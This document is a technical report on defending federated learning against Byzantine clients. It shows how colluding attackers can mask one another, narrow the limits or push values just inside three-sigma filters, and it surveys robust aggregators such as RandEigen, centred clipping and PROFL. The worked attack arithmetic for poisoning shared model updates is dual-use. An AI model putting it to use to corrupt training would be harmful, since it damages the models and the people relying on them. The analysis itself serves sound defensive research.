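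Combining updates from several rounds requires new assumptions, because the model changes between rounds and the same clients may return. Xie and colleagues avoided this by freezing the model, but a server can't do that while training. Combining coordinates would give plenty of values in one round, but it could mix different scales, which is the problem that undermined the early tail estimates. Recent federated measurements also have too few clients per round. *How Much Regularization Survives Averaging?* (2026) trains ResNet-18 across 100 clients at three levels of data skew, but only ten take part in each round. It reduces their updates to one number, which can measure how much whole updates overlap but not whether a coordinate is normally distributed.

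Even a very large sample may not be enough to identify the shape of a distribution's tail. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) simulates a one-parameter training process whose values are known to follow a power law. Despite the large number of samples, a statistical test couldn't rule out a lognormal tail, which eventually shrinks faster than any power law.

### Byzantine resilience without finite variance

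Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, replace finite variance with a weaker condition. For some h above 1 and no greater than 2, they assume that an honest client's gradient g on one random example satisfies

E‖g − ḡ‖ʰ ≤ Gʰ

Here ḡ is the client's average gradient, ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and G is a constant. They assume the same bound for g itself. Setting h = 2 gives the usual finite-variance condition, while a smaller h allows infinite variance.

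By Markov's inequality, this condition implies that g lies at least 3G from ḡ with probability at most 1/3ʰ, a bound that can replace Chebyshev's. As h falls, the bound weakens and their method's guaranteed learning speed drops. In their convergence theorem, part of the error shrinks in proportion to T^(−(h−1)/(3h−2)), ignoring logarithms, where T is the number of rounds. The table shows what both formulas imply.

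| h | Largest share at least 3G away | Increase in rounds needed to halve the shrinking error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 16 times |
| 1.5 | 19.2% | 32 times |
| 1.1 | 29.9% | about 8,200 times |

The other part of the error never disappears. It is proportional to √ε times the typical distance between honest clients' average gradients and their overall mean, where ε is the attacker share. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor under these conditions, so differences between clients limit how small the error can get even when the tails are light.

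In this method, each honest client clips its gradients, shortening any that exceed a fixed length, and sends a running average of the results. The server replaces each submission with an average of its nearest neighbours, combines these averages with a robust rule such as the trimmed mean, and takes a step of fixed length in the resulting direction. The method uses no three-sigma threshold, and clipping keeps an unusual honest gradient but limits its influence, whereas a filter would delete it. Attackers can skip clipping, so protection against them comes from the robust rule, which requires them to be a minority.

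Tao and colleagues tested this with ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and highly skewed data. On CIFAR-10, gradient clipping raised accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points in all fifteen combinations of five attacks and three robust rules. But accuracy rose only from 18.6% to 21.7% with the geometric median under an attack that reverses the sign of updates, where random guessing gives 10%. To study heavier tails, they varied how unevenly the clients shared the classes, relying on earlier evidence that skewed data produce heavier-tailed noise. They did not measure the tail index, so the gains could come from better handling of heavy tails, differences between clients, or both.

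## Finite-sample arithmetic: what attackers do to the mean and standard deviation

The distribution of honest updates matters less once attackers' updates affect the limits. In the five-client example, client E sent 100 and the others sent values near 0.10, so the mean is 20.08 and the standard deviation is 44.7. A three-sigma filter therefore accepts anything between about −114 and 154. E's value passes because it is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. A value of one million would also be 1.79 standard deviations away, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to E's distance from the mean.

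This result follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any distribution of honest values. The formulas are simplest if the standard deviation s is computed with n instead of n − 1 in the denominator. Using n − 1 makes s slightly larger, so the filter removes the same number of values or fewer.

### Chebyshev's inequality for any list of numbers

Suppose that n numbers have mean m and standard deviation s. By the definition of s, their squared distances from m add up to ns². If r of the numbers lie more than ks from m, the squared distances of those r numbers add up to more than rk²s². This can't exceed the total, so rk² is less than n, and

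r/n < 1/k²

The proof assumes nothing about where the numbers came from, so it holds whether honest clients, attackers or both supplied them. J. M. C. Scott gives essentially the same argument in an appendix to *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools* (Pearson and Chandra Sekar, 1936), but states it as a limit on each value. The i-th most distant of n values can lie at most √(n/i) standard deviations from their mean.

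The probability form of Chebyshev's inequality implies that the filter will reject few honest values. When the threshold is computed from the same values it filters, the list form limits the total number of rejections, including rejections of poisoned values. At k = 3, one pass removes fewer than one value in nine. If four of twenty clients are attackers, one pass can remove at most two values, so at least two poisoned values reach the average even if both removed values came from attackers. With any number of clients, attackers who supply 20% of the values still supply more than 10% of those left after one pass.

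A filter that tests only one side, as most score filters do, has a slightly lower ceiling. Jensen (1999), in *The Laguerre-Samuelson Inequality with Extensions and Applications in Statistics and Matrix Theory*, gives an inequality that A. V. Boyd and Douglas Hawkins published separately in 1971. The j-th largest of n numbers is at most

m + s√((n − j)/j)

In a list of n numbers with standard deviation s (computed by dividing by n), the jth largest can lie at most s√((n − j)/j) above the mean. It reaches this limit when the j largest numbers are all equal and the remaining numbers are also equal to each other. So j numbers can lie more than ks above the mean only if j/n is less than 1/(1 + k²), which is Cantelli's bound applied to a list. A one-sided three-sigma filter therefore removes fewer than one value in ten per pass.

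### Samuelson's inequality and the ten-value limit

With few clients, the filter may be unable to reject anything. Let one value lie a distance d from the mean. The other n − 1 deviations must add up to −d, and their squares are smallest when they share it equally, which makes those squares add up to d²/(n − 1). The total, ns², is therefore at least d² + d²/(n − 1), and rearranging gives

d ≤ s√(n − 1)

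With ten values, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that rejects only values beyond that distance never rejects any. With five values, the limit is two standard deviations.

The result is named after the economist Paul Samuelson, who published it in 1968 in "How Deviant Can You Be?". Jensen traces it to 1880, when the mathematician Edmond Laguerre proved an equivalent statement about the roots of polynomials but did not note that his quantities were a mean and a standard deviation. Scott's 1936 appendix also contains it.

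Dividing by n − 1 changes the limit to (n − 1)/√n standard deviations. Shiffler pointed out in 1988 that small data sets therefore can't contain an outlier more than four standard deviations from the mean. That takes at least 18 values. An outlier more than three standard deviations away takes at least 11 values with either divisor, since ten values reach only 2.85 when the divisor is n − 1.

The next table combines these limits for k = 3. Its last column, which follows from the Boyd–Hawkins inequality, gives the smallest group of attackers that can all send the same value, however extreme, without any of them being removed.

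| Values in the list | Most values one pass can reject | Attackers who always survive if they agree on a value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 |

The relevant sample size is the number of values tested, which may be smaller than the number of clients. PROFL, for example, tests ten values per coordinate in a round of twenty clients.

### How outliers hide one another

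In larger rounds a lone outlier stands out, but a second one can hide it. *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* (Iglewicz and Hoaglin, 1993) gives a made-up sample of twenty measurements, nineteen between 7.36 and 7.92 and one of 17.64. The odd value is 4.2 standard deviations from the mean, so a three-sigma rule removes it. If a second 17.64 replaces one of the ordinary measurements, both lie only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean and both stay. They would stay even if each were a million.

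Statisticians call this masking. Outliers escape detection because they inflate the standard deviation that the test uses. How far out an attacker can go depends on the attacker share ε. The derivation below is original to this report, but its limiting case agrees with the Boyd–Hawkins inequality.

Let the honest values have mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let all the attackers report the same value D. The mean of the whole list is then εD. The average of the squares is (1 − ε)σ² + εD², and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance:

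s² = (1 − ε)(σ² + εD²)

Each attacker lies (1 − ε)D from the mean. The filter keeps the attackers if the square of this distance is at most k²s²:

(1 − ε)²D² ≤ k²(1 − ε)(σ² + εD²)

Dividing both sides by 1 − ε and moving the terms in D² to the left gives

D²(1 − (1 + k²)ε) ≤ k²σ²

As long as the bracket is positive, the attackers survive if

D ≤ kσ/√(1 − (1 + k²)ε)

Once ε reaches 1/(1 + k²), the bracket is zero or negative, so the condition holds for every D. The honest values don't have to be normally distributed, because σ is the standard deviation of the values honest clients sent in that round.

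For k = 3, the critical share is 10%. The last column of the table shows how far attackers could move the mean if the server instead used a trusted threshold of 3σ around the honest mean.

| Attacker share ε | Largest D that passes | Standard deviation of all values | Shift of the mean | Shift under a trusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.35σ | 1.10σ | 0.07σ | 0.06σ |
| 5% | 4.24σ | 1.34σ | 0.21σ | 0.15σ |
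| 8% | 6.71σ | 2.06σ | 0.54σ | 0.24σ |
| 9% | 9.49σ | 2.88σ | 0.85σ | 0.27σ |
| 10% or more | no limit | no limit | no limit | 0.30σ at 10% |

With 2% attackers, the self-estimated filter does almost as well as the trusted one. Raising the attacker share from 5% to 9% quadruples the possible shift, because each attacker widens the limits for all the others.

Suppose twenty clients take part and the honest values have mean 0.10 and standard deviation 0.016, as in the earlier example. One attacker can send up to about 0.168 without being removed, compared with 0.148 under the trusted limits. If there are two attackers, the filter removes neither, whatever value they both send. If both send −0.90, they cancel the other eighteen values and bring the average to zero, and if both go lower, they reverse the direction of the step.

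Attackers below the critical share need to estimate σ and the honest mean to stay just inside the limits. At or above it, they only need to agree on which number to send. They also do best when all their values fall on the same side of the honest mean. If half of them sent D and half sent −D, they would need a share of 1/k², or 11.1%, to pass the threshold at any distance, and their values would cancel out in the average.

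Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, summarises his 1985 study of means taken after rejecting outliers. He reports that the most commonly used rule, Grubbs' test, "can barely detect one distant outlier out of 10", and that some rules can't reject one out of 20. Grubbs' multiplier varies with the number of readings, so Hampel's figure needn't exactly match the 10% for k = 3, but both rules have the same weakness.

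Hampel also says that gross errors typically make up 1% to 10% of routine scientific data. A three-sigma rule can therefore look adequate in ordinary laboratory work, especially since accidental errors seldom have the same value. Attackers can corrupt a larger share of the data and coordinate the values they submit.

### Choosing the multiplier

Raising k protects honest clients with unusual data, but it lowers the attacker share that the filter can tolerate by almost the same amount.

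| k | Honest values rejected, at most (Chebyshev) | Attacker share that survives at any distance | Fewest values for any rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 6 |
| 3 | 11.1% | 10% | 11 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 5.9% | 18 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.99% | 102 |

For a one-sided filter, the second and third columns would be identical, since Cantelli's bound is also 1/(1 + k²). In the earlier example that reaches this bound, the only client of ten with examples of a rare class sends a value far above the rest. Two attackers in a round of twenty who agree on an extreme value produce the same distribution of values. The filter uses only these values, so any multiplier high enough to guarantee that it keeps the rare-class client also admits the attackers.

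Chebyshev's inequality requires a multiplier of k = 10 for a 1% guarantee. In a round of 100 clients, no value can lie more than √99, or about 9.95, standard deviations from the mean. A filter that estimates the mean and standard deviation from the values it is checking therefore never rejects anyone at k = 10, and a single attacker could send any number.

Lowering k to 2 raises the tolerated share to just under 20%, so the filter would still fail against four attackers in a round of twenty. It would also remove about 4.6% of honest values even if they were normally distributed and there was no attack. Tolerating any share up to one half would require lowering k to 1, at which the filter removes about 32% of normally distributed values.

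### Repeating the filter

A natural remedy is to remove the outliers, recompute the mean and standard deviation, and test again, as in the Tsinghua textbook. *An Adaptive Model Filtering Algorithm Based on Grubbs Test in Federated Learning* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies the same procedure to clients' similarity scores until a pass removes no clients.

If the first pass removes nothing, later passes remove nothing either, because the list, mean and standard deviation haven't changed. Two attackers out of twenty who submit the same value survive the first pass, so they survive every later one.

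Pearson and Chandra Sekar made this objection in 1936 about a criterion that William Thompson had published the year before, which also measures each value against the mean and standard deviation of its own sample. Unlike earlier rules that assumed a known σ, Thompson's criterion controls exactly how often it rejects values from a normal sample without cause. To show that this wasn't enough, Pearson and Chandra Sekar drew up four samples of ten values and one of fifteen, all with obvious outliers. When set to make one unnecessary rejection per ten samples, the criterion found an outlier only in the sample that had a single one. Repeating the test on the other four wouldn't help, because the process "may never get started at all" if the first test rejects nothing.

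At that setting, Thompson's criterion can't reject more than one value until a sample has 11 values, more than two until it has 22, or more than three until it has 32. These minimums assume that all the other values are identical, so realistic samples need to be larger. Pearson and Chandra Sekar concluded that designing a good test requires specifying what might be wrong with the data, as well as knowing how the test behaves when nothing is wrong.

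Repeating the filter does help against attackers who send different values. Suppose that 98 of 100 clients send values near 0.10, one attacker sends 1,000 and another sends 300. The mean is about 13 and the standard deviation about 104, so the upper limit is about 325. The first pass removes the 1,000 but keeps the 300, and the average of the remaining values is 3.13 instead of 0.10. The first attacker has acted as a decoy by widening the limits enough to include the second attacker's value. On a second pass, the 300 is nearly ten standard deviations from the mean, and the filter removes it.

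The breakdown point is the smallest share of attackers that can move an estimate without limit. Hampel gives it as 0 for the mean and the standard deviation, because one sufficiently extreme value can ruin either in a sample of any size. By the author's own calculation, the decoy makes a single-pass filter hardly better. Two attackers are enough in a round of any size if the decoy's value is at least roughly √n/k times the other's, and two clients become a negligible share as n grows.

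Repeating the filter raises the breakdown point to 1/(1 + k²), again by the author's own calculation. While attackers with extremely distant values make up less than this share of the list, the most distant one must lie outside the limits. They inflate s most when they all submit the same value, and even then each is √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean, which exceeds k. The filter therefore continues until no extremely distant values are left. At k = 3 it doesn't remove the honest majority, because very distant values from a minority leave the honest ones less than one standard deviation from the mean. So a repeated three-sigma filter limits the damage from fewer than 10% of clients, but at 10% the attackers can defeat it by all submitting the same extremely distant value.

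The generalized ESD test, described by the American standards agency NIST, avoids the stall by using a different stopping rule. It removes the most extreme value and recomputes the mean and standard deviation a fixed number of times, r, even if a value looks acceptable. It compares the largest deviation at each step with a critical value for that step, and the last step to exceed its critical value determines the number of outliers. If four of twenty clients send the same enormous number, the largest deviations in the first four steps are 1.95, 2.25, 2.75 and 3.88 standard deviations. A three-sigma filter stops at the first step, while the ESD test reaches the fourth and can flag all four attackers. Unlike a plain threshold filter, however, the ESD test requires the server to choose r in advance, and if r is only two, the test ends before the fourth step.

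### Testing each value against the others

The server could also leave out the value under test when it computes the limits. A lone attacker then cannot widen its own limits, and the finite-sample bound from 1984 applies. In the five-client example, the other four clients' values would give limits of about 0.05 and 0.15, and E's value of 100 would fall outside them.

Colluding attackers still protect one another. When the server tests one of f attackers, the other f − 1 remain among the n − 1 values that set the limits. Repeating the masking calculation for this case, which is again the author's own step, shows that attackers who agree on a value survive at any distance if

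(f − 1)/(n − 1) ≥ 1/(1 + k²)

With k = 3, two attackers are enough among ten clients, and three are enough among twenty. Leaving out the tested value raises the number of attackers required by one in both cases.

The gain comes from a stricter test. If a value lies three standard deviations from the mean, with both computed from the other values, it lies only 3√((n − 1)/(n + 9)) standard deviations away once it is included in the calculation, which is 2.43 for twenty values and 2.06 for ten. An ordinary filter that includes the tested value and uses this lower multiplier would make the same decisions, including the extra rejections of honest clients.

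### Attackers who narrow the limits

Attackers can also make the standard deviation smaller. If a share ε of the clients send the honest mean, they leave the mean unchanged but reduce the standard deviation from σ to σ√(1 − ε). This narrows the limits, which can then exclude honest clients, while the attackers' values are the least suspicious in the round. This calculation is also the author's own.

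Suppose fourteen of twenty clients are honest, and one honest client, a hospital with unusual patients, sends a value 2.8σ above the honest mean, where σ is the standard deviation of the honest values. A three-sigma filter applied only to the fourteen honest values would keep it. If the other six clients are attackers and all send the honest mean, the standard deviation of the twenty values falls to 0.84σ. The hospital's value is then 3.35 standard deviations from the mean, and the filter removes it. The average of the remaining nineteen values is about 0.15σ below the honest mean, and the hospital's data contribute nothing to that coordinate.

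As the attacker share approaches one half, a three-sigma filter rejects honest clients as if its multiplier were about 2.12. For normally distributed honest values, the rejection rate would rise from 0.27% to about 3.4%. The attackers need a good estimate of the honest mean, and the effect on the average is modest compared with that of masking. But every rejected client would be honest, while to the server the filter would appear to be working as intended, rejecting a few extreme values in each round.

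## Robust-estimation theory: how far an attacker inside the threshold can move the result

A trusted threshold prevents masking, but it doesn't stop attackers from sending values just inside the limits. Suppose the server knows the honest mean μ and standard deviation σ of a coordinate, and a share ε of the clients all send μ + kσ. A filter that rejects only values beyond the cut-off keeps all of them. If the honest values average μ, the combined average is

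(1 − ε)μ + ε(μ + kσ) = μ + εkσ

With 5% attackers and k = 3, the coordinate shifts by 0.15σ.

Having the exact honest mean is the best case for the defender, but a server that had it could use it as the update and ignore the clients. In practice, the trusted centre would be a rough estimate, perhaps from a small clean dataset, and any error in it would give attackers more room on one side.

### The best multiplier for trusted limits

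The attackers' shift is proportional to k, which seems to favour a small k. But narrow limits also remove honest values. If the server knows only that the honest variance is finite, removing the honest values beyond kσ can move the mean of the rest by up to σ/k. The earlier example of one rare-class client in ten reaches this limit, since removing that client at k = 3 lowered the average by a third of a standard deviation. Attackers can push in the same direction, so the total error can be about

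εkσ + σ/k

For 5% attackers, the two parts compare as follows.

| k | Shift from attackers | Shift from rejecting honest values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10σ | 0.50σ | 0.60σ |
| 3 | 0.15σ | 0.33σ | 0.48σ |
| 4.47 | 0.22σ | 0.22σ | 0.45σ |
| 10 | 0.50σ | 0.10σ | 0.60σ |

The total is smallest at k = 1/√ε, where the attackers' shift and the other part are both √ε·σ. At this multiplier, Chebyshev's inequality also guarantees that at most a share ε of honest updates is rejected. The inequality can therefore justify a threshold, but the best multiplier depends on the share of attackers, and it is three only when about 11% of clients are attackers.

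The same multiplier fails if the server estimates the limits from the submitted values. A repeated filter has a breakdown point of 1/(1 + k²), which becomes ε/(1 + ε) when k = 1/√ε. This is slightly below ε, so there are just enough attackers for their values to pass the filter at any distance from the honest mean. For example, one attacker in a round of twenty is a share of 5%, which gives k = 4.47, but no value among twenty can lie that many standard deviations from their mean. Lowering k to 4.3 raises the breakdown point to just above 5%, but the attacker can still get a value 27σ from the honest mean past the filter and shift the average by about 1.3σ.

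### Why √ε·σ is the limit

No other rule can do much better when only the variance is bounded. Diakonikolas and Kane explain this in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), using two distributions that an attacker can make indistinguishable.

Suppose 95 of 100 clients send 0 and the other five send 4.47σ. The five may be attackers, in which case the honest mean is 0. Or all 100 may be honest, each with a 5% chance of holding examples of a rare word and sending 4.47σ. The honest mean is then 0.22σ, and the standard deviation is 0.97σ, within the assumed bound. The server receives the same list in both cases and must give the same answer, so it will be wrong by at least 0.11σ in one of them.

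For any ε, the same construction uses the value σ/√ε and gives two possible means that differ by √ε·σ. Adding clients doesn't reduce this difference, because the proportions stay the same. Diakonikolas and Kane note that the trimmed mean matches this limit in one dimension, up to a constant factor.

Stronger assumptions about the honest values lower the limit. If the honest values are normal with a known variance, the unavoidable error is of order ε·σ, and the median achieves it. With 1% attackers, the limit falls from order 0.1σ to order 0.01σ. A designer who relies on the smaller figure needs evidence of normality, but Xie and colleagues found that many individual coordinates fail even a lenient test of it.

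### Small shifts in a million coordinates

A shift of 0.15σ in one coordinate may be harmless, but attackers can shift every coordinate at once. The squared shifts add up, so the total shift across d coordinates is √d times as large as the shift in one. With a million parameters, 5% attackers and k = 3, the total shift is 0.15σ × 1,000 = 150σ.

If honest values vary independently with standard deviation σ, one honest update typically lies 1,000σ from the honest mean. The attackers' shift is only 15% of that distance, or 150σ. But the server averages the updates, which reduces the noise from 95 honest clients to about 103σ. Five attackers among 100 clients can therefore move the result further than the honest noise does.

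A score filter could catch these attackers. They are 3σ from the mean in every coordinate, so their whole updates lie 3,000σ away, three times as far as honest ones. They can avoid detection by moving only σ in each coordinate, all in the same direction. Their updates then lie 1,000σ from the mean, about as far as honest ones, and no single coordinate stands out, but they still shift the average by 50σ. Diakonikolas and Kane use this kind of attack to explain why removing distant points still leaves an error of order ε√d. The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, can have errors just as large.

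The attack depends on the attackers agreeing on a direction. If the five chose random directions at the same distance, their errors would partly cancel, and the average would shift by about 22σ. A server therefore only needs to break up groups that push the average in the same direction, without having to identify every attacker.

### Filters that look for directions of excessive variance

Diakonikolas and Kane describe a filter that searches for such groups. It treats a direction as a line through the space of updates and reduces each update to its position along that line. The server then does the following:

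1. It computes the mean and the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together.
2. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is close to what honest clients could produce, it stops and returns the mean.
4. Otherwise, it removes updates that lie far out in that direction, or gives them less weight, and starts again.

The method works because attackers can't shift the mean without adding variance. To shift it by δ in some direction, a share ε of the clients must lie δ/ε away on average, which adds about ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. In the last example, the 50σ shift adds about 50,000σ² in a direction where honest updates should have a variance of σ². Inflating the standard deviation hides attackers from a three-sigma filter that estimates its limits from the same updates, but here the server detects them by comparing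 the variance with a bound fixed in advance.

The server therefore needs a trusted bound on the honest variance in every direction. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena note in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) that without such a bound, a few corrupted updates can sometimes make the honest mean impossible to recover. Existing versions stop when the largest variance falls below about 4.5 to 9 times the honest variance, because a tighter limit would remove too many honest updates.

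Some honest updates will also lie far out in the suspicious direction. One version therefore removes updates at random, with a higher probability for those further out, so that on average it removes at least as many malicious updates as honest ones. The proof also requires the honest updates to be stable, meaning that discarding any small share of them barely changes their mean or their variance in any direction.

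Under these conditions, the error of the whole update is of order √ε·σ, without the factor √d. *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) shows that, after a simple preprocessing step, any stability-based algorithm achieves the optimal error for distributions with finite covariance. The gain over older rules depends on how the honest updates vary. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) finds a gain of up to √d when they vary about equally in all directions. The gain is smaller if most of their variation lies along a few directions.

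### How many clients the guarantee needs

Updates with finite variance are likely to be stable only if there are at least about d/ε of them, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million parameters and 5% attackers, this requires about 20 million clients.

With only 100 clients, honest noise alone can resemble a coordinated attack. The underlying distribution has a variance of σ² in every direction, but an honest update 1,000σ from the mean contributes (1,000σ)²/100 = 10,000σ² to the variance in its own direction. The largest honest variance in the round is therefore about 10,000σ². Five attackers who shift the mean by 50σ produce a variance of about 47,500σ², so a limit of 4.5 times this largest honest variance barely catches them, and a limit of nine times lets them through.

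Experiments with small samples have been more encouraging. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) reports that several robust estimators improved on the ordinary mean when the honest data were normal with a known covariance. With changes to how they prune outliers, they typically estimated the true mean about as accurately as the mean of the uncorrupted data did. However, a federated server would rarely know the covariance of its clients' updates.

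### What happens when the server splits the update

Finding the direction of greatest variance exactly takes time proportional to d³, where d is the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that this takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters, and a server may have to repeat the calculation many times in each round. Practical versions therefore split each update into chunks of about 1,000 parameters and filter every chunk separately.

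This brings back the factor √d. Attackers can stay within the variance limit in each chunk, and the errors from the chunks add up as those from single coordinates did. A model with a million parameters has 1,000 chunks, so the total error can be about 32 times the error in one chunk. Choudhary and colleagues proved that the error can grow in this way and confirmed it in experiments. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, the filter removed none of the attackers' updates, even though the server had a good estimate of the honest variance. The accuracy of a small classifier of handwritten digits fell from 94% to 7%.

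Choudhary and colleagues also argue that the heavy computation is hard to avoid. They prove that a fast aggregator with the full guarantee could be used to quickly find the direction of greatest variance for a class of inputs, and they know of no fast method for those inputs. But they estimate that approximate methods take about n²d steps, where n is the number of updates and d is the number of parameters. With 100 clients and a million parameters, that is about 10¹⁰ steps instead of 10¹⁸, so computation is a much smaller obstacle for a server with few clients.

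*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter called RandEigen that doesn't use chunks. It uses random projections to compress each update to a short list of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between updates. The list's length grows only with the logarithm of d, so finding the direction of greatest variance takes little computation. RandEigen then removes updates at random, with a higher chance of removing those far out in that direction. It normally stops when the largest variance no longer changes between passes, so the server doesn't need a bound on the honest variance. Its total computation is proportional to n × d, ignoring logarithmic factors.

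For fewer than one attacker in twelve, and under a stability condition, Lee and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most

√20 × (2/ε + 2)

times the honest standard deviation in the direction of greatest variance. The bound doesn't contain d, but it is loose. At 5% attackers the multiplier is 188, compared with 0.22 for √ε, and at 1% it rises to about 900, although fewer attackers should do less harm. If the honest standard deviation is σ in every direction, the bound of 188σ is worse than the 150σ that trusted coordinate limits allow with a million parameters. It becomes the better guarantee only above about 1.6 million parameters. With just 100 clients, honest noise in the worst direction is about 100σ, which makes the bound 100 times as large.

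RandEigen did much better in experiments than its bound suggests. The table gives the accuracy of models trained when 20% of participants were attackers using the 2023 attack. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, and the sentiment task uses the language model BERT.

| Task | RandEigen, no attack | Chunked filter, attacked | RandEigen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.5% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
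| Fashion-MNIST | 81.1% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment analysis | 92.5% | 43.7% | 92.7% |

On MNIST, each aggregation took about 2 seconds with RandEigen and 37 seconds with the chunked filter. RandEigen remained effective with up to 33% attackers, well above the fraction its proof covers. But the 2023 attack was designed for chunks and fixed variance limits, neither of which RandEigen uses, so these results don't rule out an attack tailored to RandEigen's stopping rule. Lee and colleagues also caution that an attack might succeed by biasing each training step only slightly.

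### Shifts that accumulate over rounds

A slight bias matters because it accumulates over many rounds of training. Suppose five of 100 clients shift one coordinate of the average by 0.15σ in every round. The honest average has random noise of about 0.10σ per round, so the shift is hard to distinguish from noise at first. But the total shift grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while independent noise grows only with its square root. After 100 rounds, the shift totals 15σ and the noise is about 1σ. After 10,000 rounds, they are 1,500σ and about 10σ.

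As the model moves away from the best value, the honest gradients push it back, so it won't necessarily drift forever. Suppose the model's error is (c/2)(x − x*)², where x is a parameter, x* is its best value and c measures how steeply the error rises. The honest gradient is c(x − x*), so a constant shift s in the gradient stops the model at a distance s/c from x*, where the extra error is s²/(2c). If attackers shift the gradient by √ε·σ, the extra error is εσ²/(2c). Smaller steps reduce the effect of honest noise but leave this error unchanged.

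Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that a large class of rules can't avoid an error of this order. Their theorem covers any method whose result stays the same when the clients' names are shuffled in every round, including the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and any three-sigma filter that uses only the current round's updates. For each such method, there is a simple training problem on which the error stays at least of order εσ²/c, even if all clients draw their data from the same distribution. The proof needs at least 4(1 + log t) attackers after t rounds, so it doesn't strictly cover five attackers over a long training run.

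Tracking each client's updates across rounds can separate bad luck from persistent bias. If five clients send unusually high values in one round, they may be honest clients that happened to draw unusual examples. If the same five do so in every round, chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A rule that uses only the current round can't make this distinction. Tracking fails if the attackers can change identities between rounds, and Karimireddy and colleagues show that no method can then converge to the best model. Their method therefore assumes that the same clients are Byzantine throughout.

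### Momentum and clipping

To give the server a memory, Karimireddy and colleagues have each client send a running average of its gradients, called its momentum. In each round, an honest client computes

new momentum = β × old momentum + (1 − β) × new gradient

where β lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0.99 averages over roughly the last 100 gradients. If the model changes slowly, this lowers the standard deviation of honest submissions from σ to about 0.07σ. Attackers can send whatever they like, but a constant shift of 3σ is now about 42 standard deviations from the honest mean. To stay within three-sigma limits based on the smaller spread, they must reduce it to 0.21σ. With 5% attackers, the average then shifts by 0.01σ instead of 0.15σ.

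Karimireddy and colleagues propose centred clipping as a robust rule for combining the momentum vectors. The server subtracts the previous round's result v from each submission, shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius τ to exactly τ, and adds the average of the differences to v. Each of the n clients can therefore move the result by at most τ/n in one pass, however far its submission lies from v.

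The guarantee for clipping covers up to 10% attackers and contains a constant of 4,000, so it would say little about a single round. It becomes useful with momentum because the constant multiplies the honest variance, which shrinks as training gets longer and β moves closer to 1. With T rounds, the average squared length of the gradient falls roughly in proportion to

√((σ²/T) × (1/n + ε))

This approaches zero as T grows, so the permanent error disappears. The attackers still slow training down. With 100 clients and 5% attackers, 1/n + ε is 0.06, compared with 0.01 without attackers, so reaching the same accuracy takes about six times as many rounds. Momentum removes the permanent error with any aggregation rule whose squared error is at most a constant times ε times the honest variance. A self-estimated three-sigma filter doesn't meet this condition once attackers make up 10% of the clients,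 because its error has no limit.

Karimireddy and colleagues' result assumes that all honest clients draw from the same data distribution. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) drop this assumption in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*. They describe an aggregation rule by a number κ such that the rule's squared error is at most κ times the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), where f is the number of attackers and n is the total number of clients. This lower bound is 0.06 for five attackers among 100 clients and 0.44 for four among 17.

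In their analysis, the permanent part of the squared gradient is of order

κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²)

without momentum. Here σ² is the noise from random batches, G² measures lasting differences between honest clients' gradients, and B measures how much these differences grow with the overall gradient. Momentum removes σ² from the formula but leaves G². Ruan and colleagues prove that neither formula can be improved for the whole class of rules with a given κ. Their proof constructs an especially unfavourable rule, so a particular rule may do better.

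Their experiments on MNIST separated the two sources of error by training without attackers. Momentum brought the robust rules close to ordinary averaging when seventeen clients had similar data and computed each gradient from a single example. It made almost no difference when the clients had very different data and used batches of 64. With four attackers, very different data and single-example batches, momentum reduced the error under all three attacks, but not to the level achieved by averaging only the honest clients.

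Momentum can't close this gap because some honest clients differ from the rest as persistently as an attacker does. For example, averaging the rare-disease hospital's gradients over time makes that hospital stand out more clearly from the other clients.

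## Designers' experiments with three-sigma filters

Masking makes the error of a self-estimated three-sigma filter unbounded once attackers make up 10% of a round. Yet designers of these filters report good accuracy with 30%, 40% or even 50% attackers. Most of the discrepancy comes from their experimental set-ups. In some, another part of the defence did the filtering, and in others the designers set the multiplier well below three. Few of the attackers they tested tried to stay inside the cut-off.

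### How PROFL works

Zhong and Wang built PROFL for servers that should not see the clients' gradients. Clients encrypt their gradients with a scheme that lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Two servers each hold one share of the decryption key, and the design assumes that they don't collude. In each round, the servers do the following:

1. They compute the squared distance between every two gradients and add up each client's distances to all the others.
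2. They keep the half of the clients with the smallest totals.
3. In each coordinate, one server adds the same random number to all the remaining values. The other server decrypts the results, computes their mean and standard deviation, and discards any value more than three standard deviations from the mean.
4. The server that decrypted the values takes the median of those that are left, and its partner subtracts the random number.

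The random number hides the values but leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the three-sigma test gives the same result as on the original values. The medians of all the coordinates form the combined gradient.

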